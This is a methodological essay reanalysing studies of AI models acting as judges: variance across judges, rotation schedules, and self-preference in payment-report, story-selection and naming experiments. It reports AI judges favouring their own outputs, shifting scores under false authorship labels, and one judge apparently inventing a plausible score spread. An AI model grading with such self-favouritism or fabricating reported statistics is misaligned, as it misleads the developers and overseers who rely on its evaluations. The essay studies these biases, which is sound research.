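Zhu and colleagues wanted to help developers decide how to use a limited number of judge calls, a more practical goal than the split into effects. They analyze one target at a time and divide the variance of its scores among the questions, the repeated answers to a question, the judges and a residual.

On MT-Bench, single scores vary most from question to question. The question variance is 1.53 for Qwen and 0.39 for Claude, while the judge variance runs from 0.34 for GPT to 0.95 for Qwen. But a benchmark score averages over 80 questions, which divides the question variance by 80 and leaves the judge variance unchanged if one judge scores everything. With one judge and one answer per question, the variance in Qwen's benchmark score is 0.947 from the choice of judge, 0.019 from questions, 0.003 from answers and 0.019 from the residual. In the same setup,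 the choice of judge accounts for more than 94 percent of the variance in every model's benchmark score. Adding questions would not reduce the judge variance, so the developer still could not tell whether the score reflects the model or the judge.

This judge variance is calculated separately for each target, so it includes the relationship effects on that target as well as leniency variance. Judges also spread their scores unequally, which makes the variance larger for targets far from the middle. Judges with steep slopes give Qwen scores as low as 6, while those with shallow slopes give it around 8, which is why Qwen has the largest judge variance on both benchmarks even though the same five judges score every model.

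Suppose the developer can pay for *B* judge calls per question. One option is to have all *K* judges score each answer, which leaves room for only *B*/*K* answers. Another is to collect *B* answers and draw a random judge for each. The proposal of *CyclicJudge* is to collect *B* answers and let the judges take turns, so that each scores the same number. Leaving out the question variance, which is the same for all three, the variances of the benchmark score over *n* questions are

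$$V_{\text{all}} = \frac{K\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nB} \qquad V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nB} \qquad V_{\text{turns}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nB}$$

For Qwen on MT-Bench, the numerators are 2.82, 2.70 and 1.75. Taking turns is never worse than the alternatives, because it samples as many answers as possible while weighting each judge equally. At five calls per question, it cuts the variance by 27 to 40 percent across the five models compared with choosing judges at random. With only one call per question, the judges take turns across questions instead. The questions need to be shuffled first, or one judge might get all the mathematics and another all the creative writing.

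Zhu and colleagues also drew 5,000 subsamples of their data to see how often each method puts the wrong model first. They treated the ranking from all judges and all answers as correct.

| Method on MT-Bench | Rank correlation, 5 calls | Wrong top model, 5 calls | Wrong top model, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | .716 | 51% | about 50% |
| Random judge per answer | .955 | 33% | 6.7% |
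| All five judges per answer | .969 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Judges take turns | .980 | 20% | 0.2% |

On MT-Bench, a single judge picks the wrong winner about half the time, however many calls it makes. Most of the other methods' errors put GPT ahead of Gemini, which leads by only 8.75 to 8.72. On MindEval, where Claude leads by half a point, a single judge picks the wrong winner about 20 percent of the time, and the other three methods never do at five calls or more.

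The paper calls its schedule "round-robin" in the programmers' sense of giving each worker the next job in turn. The five-by-five table is a round robin in the psychologists' sense, except that its diagonal is filled, but the method the paper recommends is a rotation, which a developer could use with judges that are not targets.

Rotation removes leniency from a comparison because the same mix of judges scores every target. If Gemini adds 0.84 to one fifth of everybody's scores, the ranking does not change. Relationship effects differ from target to target, so an equal mix doesn't cancel them. Each model's self-rating makes up a fifth of its score, so a fifth of its self effect stays in the score. By the slope estimates, this adds about 0.14 points to GPT's score on MT-Bench, several times the gap between GPT and Gemini, and about 0.2 to Claude's 4.43 on MindEval. More answers will not reduce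 these amounts, just as they do not reduce the limit that judge-by-target variance sets on other panels.

Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only each judge's average offset from the panel. If a judge is lenient on reasoning questions and strict on creative ones, that pattern becomes part of the residual, which rotation reduces at the same rate as ordinary noise. A bias that all five judges share stays in the panel average under any schedule, and correcting for it would require human ratings.

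Modelling the unwanted affinities does not fully protect a ranking either. Yu and colleagues added a source of votes that always favoured a fixed group of models and supplied about as many votes as the whole original panel. On MT-Bench votes, their method's new ranking correlated only .23 with its original ranking, compared with −.11 for the standard model. On one of the four datasets, every method's new ranking correlated negatively with its original, at around −.33.

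A simpler precaution against ordinary self-preference is to stop each model from scoring its own answers. Plain averages would then not be comparable, because a different set of four judges would score each target. On MT-Bench, Gemini would lose its most lenient judge and drop from first place to third. The developer would have to estimate target effects with the round-robin formula, or with slopes if the judges differed as much as these five in how widely they spread their scores.

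## Five models grade payment-risk reports with and without author names

*CyclicJudge* had no human ratings, so it could compare its judges only with one another. A 2026 study from Visa Research adds a panel of human experts. In the study, five models each wrote one report on payment risk, then scored all five reports, including their own, both with the authors' names shown and with them hidden. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Perplexity's Sonar.

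Payment networks give every merchant a four-digit category code, such as 5411 for grocery stores or 7995 for betting. Each report describes five levels of risk, from very low to very high, in one paragraph each, and names three typical merchant categories for each level. The judges score a report from 0 to 10 on accuracy, quality of the rationale, consistency across levels, completeness and practical use, and the overall score is the average of the five. For completeness, the judge checks whether each level covers five topics (business stability, regulation, fraud, returns and chargebacks), gives one point for each topic covered, and rescales the score from 25 points to 10.

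In the second round, the models grade the same reports, but the labels "Expert 1" to "Expert 5" replace the model names. These labels hide which model wrote each report and also suggest a human author, so either effect could change the scores.

These are the totals from the round with names. The last row shows the average scores given by 26 professionals from a payment network, who used the same five criteria and did not know which model had written each report.

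| Judge | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | **8.80** | 8.48 | 8.30 | 9.02 | 8.42 |
| Gemini | 9.32 | **9.34** | 8.76 | 9.68 | 7.96 |
| Grok | 9.16 | 8.64 | **9.08** | 9.36 | 8.76 |
| Claude | 8.80 | 8.58 | 8.32 | **9.08** | 8.10 |
| Sonar | 9.26 | 8.58 | 8.10 | 9.52 | **8.52** |
| Experts | 8.81 | 8.20 | 8.05 | 8.88 | 7.73 |

### How much of the measured bias is leniency

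The Visa researchers measure bias as consensus deviation, a judge's score for a target minus the average of the other four judges' scores. For self-ratings, the deviation is −0.33 for GPT, −0.31 for Claude, +0.77 for Gemini, +0.71 for Grok and +0.21 for Sonar. Hiding the names reduces the size of these deviations by 25.8 percent on average but doesn't change their signs. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from each model's scoring habits and not from seeing its name.

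They also say that leaving the judge out of the average is essential for "isolating genuine evaluator bias from simple scoring-scale differences". They prove that if a judge raises its self-rating by one point, its consensus deviation also rises by one point. If the average included the judge's own score, as in *CyclicJudge*, the deviation would rise by only 0.8. Leaving the judge out is an improvement, but it doesn't correct for leniency.

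For self-ratings, consensus deviation is the self-insight measure under another name, so with five models it equals the self effect plus 1.25 times the judge's leniency. The study prints every score, which makes it possible to refit the social relations model and separate the two parts. (Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

| Model | Deviation, named | From leniency | Self effect | Deviation, anonymous | From leniency | Self effect |
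|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.30 | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Gemini | +0.77 | +0.17 | +0.60 | +0.56 | −0.19 | +0.75 |
| Grok | +0.71 | +0.17 | +0.54 | +0.60 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Claude | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.06 | −0.22 |
| Sonar | +0.21 | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.16 | +0.30 |

With names shown, strictness accounts for about three-fifths of Claude's apparent modesty and two-fifths of GPT's. Leniency or strictness accounts for a little under a quarter of the figures for Gemini and Grok, and for none of Sonar's. Removing this effect changes none of the signs, so the study's division into models that rate themselves high and models that rate themselves low does not depend on the choice of measure.

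Whether self-favoring shrinks under anonymity depends on whether the analysis adjusts for how strictly each judge scores the other reports. Gemini's deviation falls from +0.77 to +0.56 when names are removed, but Gemini also scored the other reports more strictly in that round, and its self-rating rose relative to that stricter standard. With this adjustment, four of the five estimated self effects are larger without names than with them.

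I don't put much weight on that reversal either, because three of the 25 totals in the named round do not equal the average of their five criterion scores. GPT's total for Claude should be 9.22, Claude's total for GPT 9.00 and Sonar's total for Gemini 8.18. With those corrections, every self effect except Grok's stays within 0.05 of its value in the other round, and Grok's falls from +0.54 to +0.31. Hiding the names therefore made little difference for four of the models, and these results don't support a general reduction of a quarter.

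The estimates are also rough. The scatter in the other 20 cells implies a standard error of about 0.33 for each self effect, and only Gemini's +0.75 in the anonymous round is more than twice that. Each model wrote only one report, so even a solid result would apply only to Gemini's rating of that report.

The Visa researchers compare the low self-ratings of GPT and Claude, the two strongest writers, to impostor syndrome, and the high self-ratings of weaker writers to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overestimate their skill. Differences in score spread could explain the pattern more simply. In the anonymous round, GPT scored itself 0.29 below what its leniency and target effect predict, but it also scored Claude 0.34 below prediction. Claude scored itself 0.22 below and GPT 0.21 below. Both judges therefore gave the two best reports lower scores than the additive model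 predicts, whether or not they had written them. GPT's scores for the other four reports in that round ranged only from 8.42 to 8.90, while Gemini's ranged from 7.88 to 9.30, so GPT has a narrow spread like those of Qwen and Llama on MT-Bench.

When a judge rates another model, consensus deviation has the same fault as the measure in *CyclicJudge*, because the average still includes the target's rating of itself. GPT's 8.48 for Gemini is about 0.3 below the consensus, but removing Gemini's 9.34 for itself reduces the gap to 0.12.

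### Leniency shared by the whole panel

If all five judges added half a point to every score, the group mean would rise by half a point, but the leniency, target, relationship and self effects would not change. Consensus deviation would not change either, because the five judges' deviations for any target always sum to zero. A round robin measures leniency relative to the other judges, so it cannot detect leniency they all share without a standard from outside the panel.

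On average, the models score the reports 0.46 points higher than the 26 experts do when names are shown, and 0.43 points higher when they are hidden. In the named round, 23 of the models' 25 scores are above the experts' average for the same report. Excluding self-ratings lowers the 0.46 to 0.42, so most of the gap isn't due to self-preference.

GPT's rating of its own report, 8.80, is within 0.01 of the experts' 8.81. The researchers take this as a sign that models which look self-critical beside other models are in fact realistic. Splitting each judge's excess over the experts into its ratings of others and its rating of itself complicates that reading:

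| Judge | Others' reports, points above experts | Own report, points above experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.34 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Gemini | +0.56 | +1.14 | +0.58 |
| Grok | +0.57 | +1.03 | +0.46 |
| Claude | +0.25 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Sonar | +0.38 | +0.79 | +0.41 |

GPT scores the other reports a third of a point higher on average than the experts do, so it does not share their standard in general. The gap is largest for Sonar's report, the weakest, at 0.69, and smallest for the two strongest, Claude's and GPT's own. GPT's score for its own report nearly matches the experts' because GPT grades generously, its scores vary little, and the report is good. Luck also played a part, since the experts disagreed enough to leave each of their averages uncertain by about 0.15. Of the five models, Claude comes closest to grading its own report the way it grades the others.

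The experts' scores strengthen the evidence that Gemini and Grok favor their own reports. Both models' scores exceed the experts' by about half a point more on their own reports than on others', and this comparison does not rely on the rest of the panel's scores to measure the quality of the reports.

The experts and the models also rank the five reports in the same order, so the shared leniency does not seem to have distorted the ranking. The researchers also checked the models' risk levels against worldwide transaction data from 2021 to 2024. They combined fraud, chargebacks and returns into a risk score for each merchant category and correlated it with the levels the models had assigned. The correlation is .77 for Claude, .69 for Gemini, .61 for Grok, .56 for GPT and .49 for Sonar, and all but Sonar's are statistically significant.

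This check tests the models as writers, not as judges, and covers only their choice of examples. Each model placed just 15 categories, and the set was not the same for every model. With so few categories, the 95 percent range runs from about .43 to .92 for Claude and from about zero to .80 for Sonar, so the data barely support a ranking of the five models. GPT ranks second with the experts but fourth in this check.

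Some other panels have also shown shared leniency, but others have been stricter than humans or close to them. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers and five models graded answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Four of the models scored the answers 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the human graders did, while GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to security breaches, three judges were slightly stricter than a human security expert. Most judges deviate only slightly from human scores when rating the sentiment of a sentence, according to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). A correction of 0.46 points from the payment study would therefore be no use on another task.

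Human graders also differ in leniency. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts graded more generously than their Iraqi ones, so they could not tell how much of the models' higher scores on Egyptian questions reflected better knowledge. The 26 payment experts may be stricter than most in their profession.

Adding judges from more companies may not cancel a shared bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

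### Ten scoring runs in one conversation

Each score in the Visa study is the average of ten runs, reported with a standard deviation. If the ten runs were separate, they would be the replicates that *CyclicJudge* lacks for its judges. The study's outline of its algorithm describes a loop of separate evaluations, but the printed prompt instructs the judge to perform the ten runs itself, "using Temperature = 0.7", and report the average and standard deviation. The judge does this for all five reports in one conversation, over six messages. A prompt can't change the temperature, which is set in the software running the model. If the researchers followed the printed prompt, the judge wrote the standard deviations itself and may not have calculated them from ten separate scores.

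Some of the printed figures support this. The rubric describes its bands in whole numbers, and ten whole-number scores that average 9.3 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.46. Excluding completeness, Grok reported 20 criterion scores in each round. All 20 in the named round could come from ten whole-number scores, but 15 in the anonymous round could not, including a 9.3 ± 0.3 and a 9.7 ± 0.1. Either Grok switched to fractions of a point between rounds, or it made up a plausible spread. Three totals don't match their criterion scores, which could be because the judges did the arithmetic in their replies or because of a copying error.

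The scores also changed between rounds by more than the reported spreads can explain. Gemini gave Grok's report 8.76 with names and 8.16 without, while GPT gave it 8.30 with names and 8.74 without. If the ten runs were independent, these averages should be uncertain by about 0.1 at most. Sonar gave Gemini's report 7.4 for completeness with names and 8.9 without, although the text was unchanged and the criterion amounts to counting topics. The names may have affected these judges in different ways, or a judge's scores may vary from one conversation to the next. Each judge had only one conversation per round, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

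Research on random numbers gives a reason to distrust the spread of scores that a model produces on request. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to draw numbers from simple distributions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the payment judges, did not pick evenly among the digits 0 to 9 over 1,024 separate calls. When it could see its earlier draws, it tended to avoid numbers close to recent ones, so the draws were no longer independent. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) compares numbers generated in one response with numbers from separate requests. The best model matched 40 percent of the requested distributions in one response, while 10 of 11 models matched none in separate requests. Scoring a report differs from drawing random numbers, but both results suggest that ten scores in one reply are a poor substitute for ten calls.

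Earlier scores can also pull later ones toward them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges fixed answers to score from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that included a low score from a supposed earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, another of the payment judges, had the largest average drop, 0.71 points. In the payment study, a judge that has just given a report a 9 can see that score when it starts the next run. If the 9 pulls the next score toward it, the spread across runs would be too small.

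The same dependence may carry over from one report to the next. The prompt lists GPT's report first and Sonar's last, and requires the evaluations in that order. If being first raises a report's scores or being last lowers them, that bias becomes part of GPT's or Sonar's target effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, avoids this by scoring each response in its own prompt.

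Scores do vary across genuine repeats. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses ten times each, and even the best judges differed from their own most common score about a quarter of the time. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 separate calls for every combination of judge, text, prompt and temperature, but based their margins of error on the 20 texts, not the number of calls. By the same logic, the payment study would need several reports from each model, scored in separate conversations and in shuffled order, before its self effects could be attributed to the models themselves.

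## Ten models judge story selections under true and false author labels

The payment study hid the authors' names but left each report's wording in place, so a judge could still have favoured its own style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Songeun Chae and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST, removes the wording from its main experiments. The models choose items from a fixed list, and the judges score the choices.

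The list contains 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models each picked the 20 they judged most useful for writing a single story, and repeated this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. All ten then scored every selection three times without being told which model had made it, giving 9,000 judgments. Many studies of AI judges lack such repeated scores. The judges gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence (whether the constraints fit into one story), dimensionality (whether they depend on one another for their meaning) and tellability (whether the story would have a point). The main score is the average of the four.

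Every model picks from the same sentences, so a selection doesn't reveal a model's prose style, but the models still choose differently. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically share 11 or 12 of their 20 constraints, while two random selections would share about two. Chae and colleagues tested whether these choices identify the model, using a simple classifier that predicts a selection's source from the five most similar selections. It is right 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. It identifies all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 and all 30 by Llama 4 Maverick, but only four by Grok 4.3 and three by Mistral Large 3, whose choices show so little pattern that a judge could hardly recognise them.

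### Raw gaps and the model that adjusts them

These are the average scores each judge gave its own selections and everyone else's in the blind round:

| Judge | Own selections | Others' selections | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
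| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

The raw gap is the social-comparison measure, so a model that chooses well will seem to favour itself. Kimi has the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rates Kimi's selections highly. The gap also depends on which quality is being scored. Kimi scores its own selections 2.28 points higher than others' for coherence and 1.04 points lower for originality.

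To separate self-preference from the rest, Chae and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates some of its terms as draws from a wider population:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection} + \text{residual}$$

The judge term is leniency, and the selector term is the target effect. The selection term measures how much better or worse one set of 20 constraints is than the same model's other sets. "Self" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise, so β<sub>S</sub> is the average self effect across the panel. The residual contains everything else, including relationship effects and error.

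With all ten judges, β<sub>S</sub> is +0.181, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.23. But Llama and Mistral barely separate good selections from bad ones. For every quality, each gives at least 81 percent of its ratings to two adjacent scores. Without these two judges, β<sub>S</sub> drops to +0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Chae and colleagues conclude that apparent self-preference largely disappears after controlling for leniency and selection quality.

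### Why the average disappears

The controls cannot have removed it. The ten raw gaps in the table average +0.182, the same as the "controlled" coefficient, and the two also match for each of the four qualities. In a full table where every judge is also a target, a judge's leniency raises its self-rating and its other ratings equally, and the target effects sum to zero across the ten models. Both therefore drop out of the average gap whether or not the regression includes them, although the controls do matter for any one model's self effect.

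Dropping Llama and Mistral changed the result, even though their own raw gaps are close to zero. Without them, the average raw gap rises to +0.23, while the controlled coefficient falls to +0.003. For both to happen, the other eight judges must rate Llama's and Mistral's selections about one point below everyone else's. Llama and Mistral do not mark their own selections down in the same way, so each appears to overrate itself by about 0.8 points, a false self effect like Qwen's on MT-Bench. Two such effects among ten judges add about 0.16 to the average, which is most of the 0.181.

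Excluding the two judges was therefore reasonable, although fitting a separate slope for each judge would have solved the problem without an arbitrary cutoff. Some of the other eight judges may also use the scale unevenly, and the regression has no term for that.

### Ten self-ratings, however many scores

The interval of ±0.05 is much too narrow. The regression uses 900 self-scores, but they come from only ten pairs of judge and target, the diagonal of the table. The regression also has no term for how a particular judge reacts to a particular model's selections. If Kimi likes the kind of story that GPT-5.5 tends to assemble, this affects all 90 scores Kimi gives GPT-5.5, but the regression treats those scores as nearly independent.

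The cost is easy to work out. The average self effect is the mean of ten diagonal cells minus the mean of 90 others, so its standard error is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{90}\right)\left(\sigma^2_{\text{relationship}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{90}\right)$$

The main regression in effect sets the relationship variance to zero, and its reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.026. If relationship effects instead have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error becomes about 0.14.

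An appendix to the study partly fixes this by refitting the regression with a "random slope", which gives each judge its own self effect. The average stays at +0.181, but its interval widens to between −0.08 and 0.44, which includes zero. None of the four qualities shows significant average self-preference either. Originality had shown a small but significant effect in the opposite direction (−0.144), which also loses its significance. The estimated spread of self effects between judges ranges from 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality. Chae and colleagues take this to mean that judges differ markedly in how they treat their own work.

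That reading requires judges' ratings of their own selections to scatter more than their ratings of other models' selections, and the refit doesn't compare the two. Judges have different tastes, so the 90 off-diagonal cells presumably scatter as well, but the refit still includes no relationship effects for them. If those cells also scatter by 0.4 points, a judge's reaction to its own selections is no more unusual than its reaction to any other model's. Adding a term for every pair of judge and target would show whether they do.

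The same correction applies to the near-zero result. With eight judges and a spread of 0.41, the interval around +0.003 is about ±0.3. The blind round therefore gives no good evidence of self-preference, but it doesn't rule out a modest average effect, such as a quarter of a point.

### The same selection under two labels

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, but half of these labels were false. For each judge, they first built 40 pairs, matching one of its own selections with one by another model that it had scored almost the same in the blind round (within 0.25 points on average and one point on each quality). The judge then scored each selection twice, once with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and once with a prompt that attributed it to "another language model". This gives a 2×2 design that crosses the real source with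 the stated source. The prompts don't name any models, so a famous name cannot affect the score.

The "own" label raises scores by an average of 0.43 points, with increases of 0.57 for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. The real source makes almost no difference (+0.02), as expected, because the pairs were matched on the judge's own earlier scores. The interaction between real and stated source is more informative. It is −0.01, which means that false labels shift scores about as much as true ones, so the judges show no sign of detecting when the prompt misattributes their own choices.

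The table shows how each judge's average score moved from its blind baseline:

| Judge | Under "own" label | Under "other" label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
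| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges score a selection higher when it is labeled "own". This effect holds when the ten judges are treated as the whole sample, with an interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.55, but the blind finding does not hold under the same test. Sensitivity to the label also seems to be separate from blind self-preference, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the most negative raw gap in the blind round and the largest reaction to the label.

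On average, the "own" label raises scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowers them by 0.28. Both effects are significant for six judges. These separate effects are less certain than the total difference between the labels. Unlike the blind prompt, the labelled prompt explains that a model chose the constraints as the most useful for one story, and this explanation alone might shift scores. Matching on noisy scores can also make the second set of ratings drift. Neither problem affects the difference between labels, because judges rate the same selections under both.

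Labelling a panel's answers this way would raise the average self effect in the social relations model by about 0.43 points, even if the answers stayed the same. Most of the increase would come from judges giving other models lower scores.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment with research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Simple favouritism would not explain the lower feasibility scores. Perhaps the label makes a proposal seem bolder and therefore harder to carry out.

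### When the label is a name

A model's real name can influence judges through its reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 judged blog posts with no labels, true labels and two sets of false labels. The Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them. This made Claude look self-preferring and Gemini self-deprecating, but when a name shifts every judge's scores in the same direction, it changes the target effect, not the self effect.

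A judge may also fail to identify itself by name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models put one of two model names next to each word in a list of good and bad words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with good words and their rivals' names with bad ones 87 to 98 percent of the time. When the researchers reached GPT-4o through its API, the connection that software uses, the figure fell to 51 percent against Claude and 53 percent against Gemini, where 50 would mean no preference. When asked which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered Claude 2.0.

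That confusion made it possible to test how telling a model its identity changes its preference. One line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT restored the preference, at 91 and 94 percent. When the line instead said it was a rival, GPT-4o favoured the rival in more than 99 percent of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched its preference to Claude when told it was Claude, but was close to neutral when told it was ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues had made up.

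The preference also appeared in practical decisions, though it was usually weaker. When GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised ChatGPT at 5.17 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. Across such vignettes, which also covered security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option tied to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests.

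These experiments measure attitudes towards a name, not how models grade their own work, but they suggest that printing "GPT" above a report may have a different effect from telling GPT that the report is its own. That could be one reason showing the names changed so little in the payment study.

Even directly telling a model who wrote something doesn't always change its judgment. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that stating authorship had little effect on how models judged code and computer actions, but models judged the same action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used drafts that broke a checkable rule, such as a requirement to write in capitals, and offered models a correction that a program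 had verified. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3 percent of these corrections and other models rejected 20.4 percent, a difference of −5.1 points (interval −12.9 to +2.7).

The gaps for individual models in that experiment ranged from −28 points for Llama to +5 for GPT-4o mini, but differences in leniency explain most of the variation. All four models rejected about 15 percent of the corrections to their own drafts, while the models standing in for an outsider rejected between 8.8 and 43.6 percent. Labels may influence open-ended judgments, like those about stories, more than judgments on questions with a checkable answer. So far this is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their models and prompts.

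### Recognising one's own text

Most AI judges are given no author label, so any self-preference must come from the answer itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Shown two summaries of a news article, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5 percent of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 percent, and their self-preference rose as their recognition improved.

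Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this did not prove the causal claim. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell along the same line. They also swapped the source labels on pairs of summaries, an early form of the KAIST experiment. On one news dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary had their own label. The swap had no clear effect on these two models on the other dataset, or on Llama 2 on either dataset.

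Later tests found much less recognition. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models guess which of them had written a text. They were right 10.9 percent of the time for short texts and 10.3 percent for longer ones, barely above chance. For the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, most models did worse than a model that always answered no.

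Bai and colleagues showed models one text at a time, and Panickssery and colleagues also found recognition much weaker without a second text for comparison, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Recognition is therefore harder for judges that score answers one at a time, as in the KAIST study. A model may also respond differently to its own text without being able to identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), each of five models was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. In a wider comparison, the effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion.

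### Familiar wording

That lower uncertainty points to a simpler explanation, which doesn't require judges to recognise their own text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because it consists of words the model was likely to generate. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that judges favour familiar, low-perplexity text, which usually includes their own answers.

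Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference against human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5 percent when they preferred the other one. The difference gives a bias score of 0.520, the highest of eight models. Most of the models whose perplexity the researchers could calculate favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not the model had written them. But OpenAI doesn't provide the figures needed to calculate GPT-4's perplexity, so they could not test whether this preference explains GPT-4's bias.

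*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families voted on pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. Comparing one judge's support for different families instead would have been misleading, as in the earlier social-comparison problem, because that measure correlated .95 with the families' ability.

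Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token (a word or part of a word) as text from other families. Adding predictability to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes 61 percent of the preference. Something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer contains, could make a text both predictable and appealing to a judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* raises a different possibility, that judges err on hard questions for reasons unrelated to authorship.

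### Disguising the author

If recognition or familiarity drives self-preference, then disguising a judge's answer should weaken it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with reading-comprehension questions, concentrating on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In those cases, picking an answer as one's own and preferring it correlated at .63. The researchers then had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality, but the judges became better at choosing the right answer:

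| Judge | Right answer chosen, before | After | Own answer recognised, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

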